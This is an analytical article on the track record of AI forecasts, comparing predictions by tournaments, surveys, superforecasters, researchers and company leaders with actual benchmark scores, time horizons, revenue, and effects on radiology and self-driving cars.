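In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. The questions had time horizons from six months to more than six years and covered benchmarks, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

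For each question, Prieto found the percentile at which the outcome fell in the crowd's final forecast. If a forecaster has no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all questions, they were close enough to even that a statistical test detected no bias. However, the crowd tended to underestimate benchmark results and overestimate figures for computing power and research papers. It was also slightly too optimistic about the economic indicators, but that could have been chance.

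Opposite errors can cancel when all the questions are counted together. Suppose half the questions are of one kind, with outcomes spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the forecasts, and half are of another kind, with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and the 50th. The whole set then looks unbiased, although the forecasts were consistently too low on the first kind and too high on the second.

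The crowd was also not very accurate. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with an average of 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. The log score rewards forecasters for putting high probability near the true value, and a forecaster who treats every allowed answer as equally likely scores zero.

Prieto warned that some of the questions had little to do with AI. A list of the world's top supercomputers, for example, mostly tracks machines that scientists use for simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Still, earlier forecasts also showed no consistent tendency to guess low. A group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists showed no bias on 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020. A July 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions found weak signs that people expected faster progress than occurred.

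### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological threats made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

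| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count as fewer than four separate surprises. If they had been independent, a forecaster with good judgement would very rarely have given all of them such low probabilities.

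The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

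Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or a rule that continued the recent trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so their success does not show that they would have predicted a sudden jump on MATH.

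Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts with his own. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% by 2024, which suggests that many of them hadn't considered Minerva's 50.3%. They raised their forecasts before the final round. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

Another participant, who commented on Steinhardt's review and had also entered the Hypermind contest, withdrew from the tournament's MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Forecasters with private knowledge may thus be unable to use it, and the group's median then reflects the forecasts of people who know less.

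### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences provide another record. The first large survey in the series, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Levermore (2023) scored their predictions about narrow tasks, such as playing particular games. They had expected developers to meet nine of the milestones by the time of scoring, and developers had met ten. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.21. Lower scores are better.

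Levermore then recalculated the researchers' score with different dates. It would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. Their timing was therefore roughly right on average, although answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, only a little worse than they did. Levermore counted only milestones that developers had met publicly, so any met in secret could make the forecasts look earlier relative to events than they were.

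Researchers were less sure about AI in general. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 296 researchers, most of whom responded in late 2019. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. The team could match the answers of 49 people who had also responded in 2016. Their date for a similar milestone moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could have been chance in so small a group.

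In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 group gave a 50% chance by 2060, and the 2023 group by 2047. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved by 13 years in about a year, during which ChatGPT launched.

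AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave three dates or three probabilities for each question, and the survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The results depended heavily on the form of the question, so no single number can represent what AI researchers believe. Respondents who were given a probability and supplied the year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given years and supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer was 2116.

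The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Most groups answered at similar rates, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern, about all such surveys, that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field. That bias would make forecasts too early, yet the worst known error in the series was a forecast that was too late.

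The next survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). It asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

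The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. A single proof would not show that the group's whole range of answers was wrong, because that median still allows some chance of an early success. Hundreds of results within two years of the survey are much harder to put down to chance. Researchers who build AI had expected it to do ordinary programming much sooner. In 2023, they gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a complete website for processing payments by 2028.

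Todd, who writes about AI, had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, though he argued in a March 2025 essay that AI as capable as humans might arrive by 2030. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the change. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

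### A group that was close for 2025

Some forecasters came fairly close. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI scores for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
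|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

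The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On a log-odds scale, forecasters expected about half the progress that occurred on Cybench and about twice the progress that occurred on SWE-Bench Verified. Some underestimated Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills. Many expected companies to keep training their models for SWE-Bench Verified, which featured in product announcements.

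Between 127 and 149 people gave valid intervals for each benchmark. For four of the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the result was near or above the ideal 80%. The comparison is rougher for OSWorld, because Epoch AI raised its reported result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the analysis, and the OSWorld team replaced most of the tasks in July 2025. RE-Bench's final figure also covered only five of its seven tasks.

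OpenAI announced o3 while people were still entering forecasts. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. Some entrants had overreacted to the jump in score from 2% to 24%. The 24% figure came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch AI's later tests gave o3 at most 18.7%.

About 73% of the participants reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Participants who expected it later forecast benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could have been chance.

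The forecasters also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for the ability to act independently would do the same, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but that happened too. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers judged the group's forecasts about right on benchmarks but much too low on AI companies' revenue.

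These results do not show that people who expect fast progress are generally better forecasters. Progress was fast in 2025, and enthusiasts will look accurate in any fast year. On SWE-Bench Verified, the only one of the five benchmarks where progress clearly fell short, they expected too much.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began collecting forecasts in the summer of 2025, from a wider range of participants than the AI Digest survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and the panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about a 6% chance each year, so a solution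 in 2026 would have surprised the panel. The panel's forecast was much closer than those of the researchers who answered in December 2024, though its question was easier because substantial help from AI was enough.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists predicted lower scores. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters, who had entered their forecasts at least six months before Todd, had expected 40% at the end of 2025.

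The score also rose much faster in 2026 than in 2025. It went from o3's 24% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later, an increase of about 0.8 in log-odds. If the log-odds had kept rising at that rate, the score in September 2026 would have been about 55%, or about 61% using Epoch AI's lower figure for o3 as the starting point. A forecaster who continued the 2025 trend would have been more accurate than nearly everyone on the panel, but still more than 30 points too low.

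The panel made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the survey of November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI could solve.

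The 33% is a rough measure, because with so few problems one lucky solution adds almost seven points. The forecast was still too low, because 14% is only about two problems, while 33% is five and developers had a full year left to improve on it. Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, but that figure may come from another model or another set of problems, since the site regularly adds new problems.

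AI came close to the panel's year-end forecast of its time horizon before the survey had even closed. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked for the longest time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The best at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd dates the event to April, but METR updated its benchmark in May. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have known the new figure.

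The experts' forecast is very close to what a doubling time of seven months would give. There were about 8.4 months left in the year, so the calculation is

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The same calculation gives about 7.6 hours with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he judged that his forecast was on track.

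The median expert in the same survey gave an even chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or roughly five months if the horizon at this success rate also doubles every 3.6 months.

A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, argued that the summary had misreported how likely experts thought slow, moderate and rapid progress to be by 2030. That dispute does not affect the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores.

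### A forecaster who was too low and a scenario that was too fast

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. She had placed third among 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher in case the faster recent trend continued.

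Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had estimated many of the human times instead of measuring them. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

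Her revision may prove too high. In November, METR estimated the newest models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, it is well above her January median and at the top of her January range, but far below 100 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months, and only six weeks of the year were left.

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that describes, month by month, how AI might advance until it far surpasses people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, checked many of its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they judged that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in a July update they raised this to about 75%. An event predicted for 12 months after the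 scenario's start would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace, or 16 months at 75%.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s predictions varied widely. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. METR's time horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's central model. A graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up the work of AI researchers.

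Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method of averaging. Averaging within each category of prediction first gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the separate predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought this a worse guide. The scenario was their single most likely course of events. Todd notes that this comes earlier than their median, because they thought events were more likely to run far behind the scenario than equally far ahead of it. A scenario of that kind should usually look somewhat too fast.

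In 2021, Lifland predicted scores on the same benchmarks as the Hypermind entrants, and the 2022 MATH result was above almost all of his range. In 2025, he helped write a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred.

### Who erred most

Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Leaders rarely attach probabilities to these predictions, so they are harder to score than tournament forecasts. By Todd's own scoring, three of his formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the two that missed were both much too low.

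Superforecasters made most of their large errors on AI in 2022, and the gap between them and the experts had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026. In the LEAP survey, superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon than experts did and thought eight-hour tasks would come two years earlier. The public still expected the least progress. Measured in years, the AI researchers of December 2024 made the largest error, with a median forecast for a famous mathematics problem that was almost three decades too late. The AI Digest group was the most accurate, but its members had volunteered through a newsletter for people who already followed AI closely.

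Several of the records also depend on the same few benchmarks and people:

- The Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and at least one person took part in both. Some of Metaculus's questions about MATH were meant to resolve identically to Hypermind's, according to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The Metaculus tournament that Prieto studied also ran in parallel on Hypermind.
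- FrontierMath was in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP. SWE-Bench Verified was in the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027*.
- LEAP, Cotra and *AI 2027* all relied on METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's method would affect all three.
- Todd is a member of the LEAP panel whose forecasts he scored, and the group behind *AI 2027* helped to analyse the AI Digest survey.

The eight records are therefore not eight independent tests. Most of the early evidence comes from the MATH and MMLU surprises of 2022 and 2023, and most of the recent evidence from FrontierMath and the time horizons. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the most independent of the other records, because nobody had to design a test or choose a scoring rule to recognise them.

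| Record | Who made the forecasts | Forecast | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 60 to 70 paid entrants | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022; 70.4% on robustness | 50.3%; 66.6% | The MATH record came on the closing day; small prizes |
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Website users competing for prizes | 69 questions on benchmarks, computing power, papers and the economy | Benchmarks higher than expected, computing power and papers lower, no bias overall | Some questions had little to do with AI |
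| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal performance in July 2025 | Four related AI outcomes |
| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | AI solves a famous open problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026; AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October | Answers to such surveys vary with the wording |
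| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | 421 volunteers who follow AI | 40% on FrontierMath; 88% on SWE-Bench Verified; 62% on Cybench | 40.7%; 80.9%; 82% | One fast year; many enthusiasts |
| LEAP, 2025–26 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Median expert: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026; time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025; 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 | Only 15 programming problems; some answers may postdate the new time horizon |
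| Cotra, January 2026 | One experienced forecaster | Time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November | Very few long tasks to measure |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A small team of writers | A scenario with dated numbers | About 65% of the predicted pace by February 2026, 75% by July | Graded by its own writers |

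## Have forecasts of AI's use and effects been too low as well?

Forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low, but forecasts of AI's use and effects have erred both ways. The best-known errors, about radiologists and self-driving cars, were too high, while forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to *Is the singularity near*, a page on a teaching website about medical scanning, he called it "completely obvious" that within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

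The economist Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images from his advice to stop training doctors. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on how hospitals work. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and did not object.

The advice was bad. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Radiology had a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The American College of Radiology expects about a fifth more radiologists by 2055, but a shortage about as bad as today's, because demand for scans will grow too.

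The prediction about images was partly right. Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products that beat doctors in tests for hundreds of diseases. But accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

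AI's improvement at reading medical images did not eliminate radiologists' jobs, partly because of rules and insurance. US regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. A company that retrains its model also needs a new approval. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

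Radiologists also do much more than read images. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, reading took up only 36% of their time. If AI did all of it, and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56 times, as many scans. Hospitals would then still need as many radiologists if demand grew by 56%. Growth that large is plausible, because imaging per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when digital systems replaced film and doctors got results faster. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. By the same calculation, someone who spends 80% of the day reading could handle five times as many scans, and demand is unlikely to grow that much.

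Widespread use does not guarantee a benefit either. By 2010 American clinics used an older kind of software to help read about 74% of mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A forecaster in 1998 who expected both rapid adoption and better diagnosis would have been right only about adoption.

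### Self-driving cars

Zimmer, the co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in the 2016 essay *Lyft Co-Founder* that self-driving cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". In August 2016, Ford (2016) said it planned to put a "high-volume, fully autonomous" level 4 car into a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service by 2021. A level 4 car drives itself under set conditions, such as within one city, and needs no person ready to take over.

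Neither happened by 2021. Five years later, Alphabet's Waymo runs a service much like the one Ford described. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, counted 13 metropolitan areas and listed fleet sizes from Bloomberg that add up to a little over 3,600 cars, plus a few dozen in each of the newest cities. That is far too few to provide most of the rides on a national service. In some of those cities, only people on a waiting list could ride at first. Waymo announced on October 14, in *From the road* (2026), that anyone with the app could now order a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

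Use of driverless taxis is growing quickly. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. However, Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and nearly half of the miles its cars drove in California between July and September had no passenger aboard. Waymo's staff also helped the cars remotely about four times per 100 rides.

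Zimmer and Ford correctly predicted that the technology would work but got the timing wrong. Someone who concluded in 2021 that driverless taxis were pure hype would also have been wrong, and would have had little reason to notice the mistake until a service opened nearby.

### Ninety percent of code, and other promises from company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within months. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent predictions, grades this forecast as missed, using a 2025 deadline.

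Whether and when the forecast came true depends on whose code one counts. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code at companies that produce a tenth of all code, and 30% everywhere else. Amodei's forecast would be true of those companies, but AI would write only 36.5% of all code. People who work at an AI company could easily assume that the rest of the industry uses AI as much as they do.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. At 25%, roughly the figure that Google's chief executive gave for his company in late 2024, AI writes one line for every three that people write. At 90%, it writes nine lines for every one. If programmers kept writing as much as before, AI's output would have to grow 27-fold to reach 90%, and the total amount of code would grow 7.5-fold, though much of the extra code might be of little use. If the total stayed the same,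 programmers would write only about 13% as much as before. AI could therefore reach 90% without replacing any of programmers' work, or by replacing most of it.

AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a multi-step task, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. The *AI 2027* scenario, which was too fast on most measures, was more cautious about agents. It predicted that those of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage", and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this correct. It also predicted that specialised coding agents would change programming out of public view. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate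 of more than $500 million a year.

### Revenue grew faster than forecast

AI companies' sales have exceeded nearly every forecast. The usual measure is *annualised revenue*, a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo, and Todd. In the last column, a number above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
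|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.1 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) | 1.7 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | 1.1, with five months left |
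| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | About 0.6% | 0.3 |

The AI Digest group forecast benchmarks fairly accurately but underestimated revenue by almost half. Only 57.7% of the participants' 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question in the survey. Some participants may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 participants who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the total.

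About half of the error came from an old starting point. The organisers gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, while actual growth from $6.4 billion was about 4.8-fold. The old starting point and the low growth rate each made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4, and these multiply to the full factor of 1.9. The calculation leaves out xAI's revenue at the end of 2024.

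Participants' main justification for the low growth rate was past growth. Many extended a trend of two- to threefold growth a year, which is a reasonable method, but revenue then grew faster than the trend. The superforecasters' $90 billion also assumed very fast growth, since it was about three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at the end of 2025, but it was still too low.

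Some forecasts have been too high, even about money. *AI 2027* predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value only in October. Todd forecast $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and thinks this may be too high, though still within his range.

The forecast for work tasks was lower than it looks. According to the quarterly survey of American workers' AI use, AI already assisted 4.1% of work hours in the second half of 2024. If the forecasters were predicting the same quantity, they expected no growth in more than a year. But hours and tasks are not quite the same, and the survey's researchers have since revised some of their early adoption figures upwards, so the forecasters may have started from a lower number. Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027 could be too high, since the share of hours was only 6.3%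 in the spring of 2026.

### Public concern, politics and the economy

The AI Digest survey also asked what percentage of Americans would name "computers/technology advancement" as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The figure was about 0.4% when the survey began. The median forecast was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%. Some participants predicted more than 5% because they expected AI to put many people out of work or alarm them about safety.

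The question measures public concern narrowly, because each person names only the most important problem. Someone who worries about AI every week may still answer "inflation". The forecasters were wrong about how AI would rank against other worries, but they may have been closer on how many people worried about it.

Three-quarters of the participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. People who hold that view may expect others to adopt it quickly. Epoch AI's analyst compares this mistake to technologists overestimating the importance of their technology, a common complaint among economists.

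Forecasts about politics and culture show a similar pattern. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write out their reasoning and later work as agents, and that by 2023 AI revenue would cover training runs costing more than $100 million. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and AI that changed people's political views. He has since said that the propaganda was less severe than he feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. In *AI 2027*, which he helped write in 2025, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

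Nardo argues that capability follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend, while politics does not. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had worse data on AI's effects than on benchmarks. Nardo's argument fits the misses on propaganda and China, but it does not explain the revenue errors. Revenue also followed a curve, and forecasters who extended it were still too low.

Most forecasters were about right on the wider economy. Todd and most other members of the LEAP forecasting panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Federal Reserve economists also found only small effects on productivity and jobs. The forecast deserves limited credit, because large economic changes are rare, a person who knew nothing about AI would have predicted the same, and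 nobody had to define "large".

The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic can triple in a year without visibly changing GDP. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so even if all of the two companies' $100 billion came from American customers, it would be about 0.3% of the total. Large effects would have to come from what customers do with the tools, and firms may pay for AI long before they reorganise around it.

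The crowd in the earlier Metaculus tournament had forecast slightly too high on economic indicators, perhaps by chance. Prieto also found that when the crowd was too optimistic about anything, it was usually far too optimistic, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. He considered whether AI might advance quickly on tests while its effects lag, but warned that most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

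### What the high forecasts have in common

A mistake in medicine or driving can kill someone and leave somebody liable, which explains why insurers resist software that works without a radiologist and why Waymo expands one city at a time. A person who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ask again. Liability cannot explain the other high forecasts, though, because it doesn't affect how much people worry about AI, and faulty code is often easy to fix.

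Dependence on other organisations fits more of the cases. Hinton's advice would have made sense only if regulators, insurers and hospitals had all changed their rules. Zimmer needed a carmaker to supply the vehicles and states to allow them on the road, and Kokotajlo's political predictions needed governments and voters to act. OpenAI and Anthropic needed only customers willing to pay. If each necessary party independently has an 80% chance of acting in time, the chance of success is 80% with one party but only 33% (0.8^5) with five. A forecaster who looks only at the technology will be much too confident about anything that needs five parties.

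Vague wording makes a forecast hard to score, but it does not by itself make the forecast too high. A defender of Hinton can say that AI now reads many images better than doctors, while a critic can point to the number of radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger scores his remark by whether demand for radiologists fell, which is closer to his advice than to his prediction. Amodei's "code" and Altman's "workforce" are similarly vague. Revenue forecasts are much easier to check, which is probably why the clearest underestimates involve numbers that companies and analysts publish.

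Company leaders also gain from high forecasts, which attract investors, customers and staff. Three of the four missed predictions on AI Forecast Ledger came from the heads of AI companies, and Zimmer and Ford both had services to promote. But commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the volunteers who overestimated public concern had nothing to sell. Gans offers a different reason for Hinton's mistake, writing that scientists often extend what they know about a technology into advice on matters they don't fully understand.

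Forecasters' incentives are a weaker guide to their accuracy about AI progress than they might seem. In Todd's review, AI company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while people with no stake in the companies were much too pessimistic. Someone who ignored all the companies' predictions because they had something to sell would have missed useful information about capability and revenue.

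### Which mistakes people remember

People still retell Hinton's remark ten years later, but not always accurately. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes it as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists do within five years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses "obsolete" in its headline, a word Hinton did not use in the transcribed remark. Both leave out "It might be ten years." *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a co-written opinion article from November 2026, sets the remark beside a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage is no evidence about Hinton's prediction, because technologists operate the scanners, while radiologists interpret the images. Jones and his co-author also raise the possibility that AI is taking over the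 routine tasks on which beginners used to learn.

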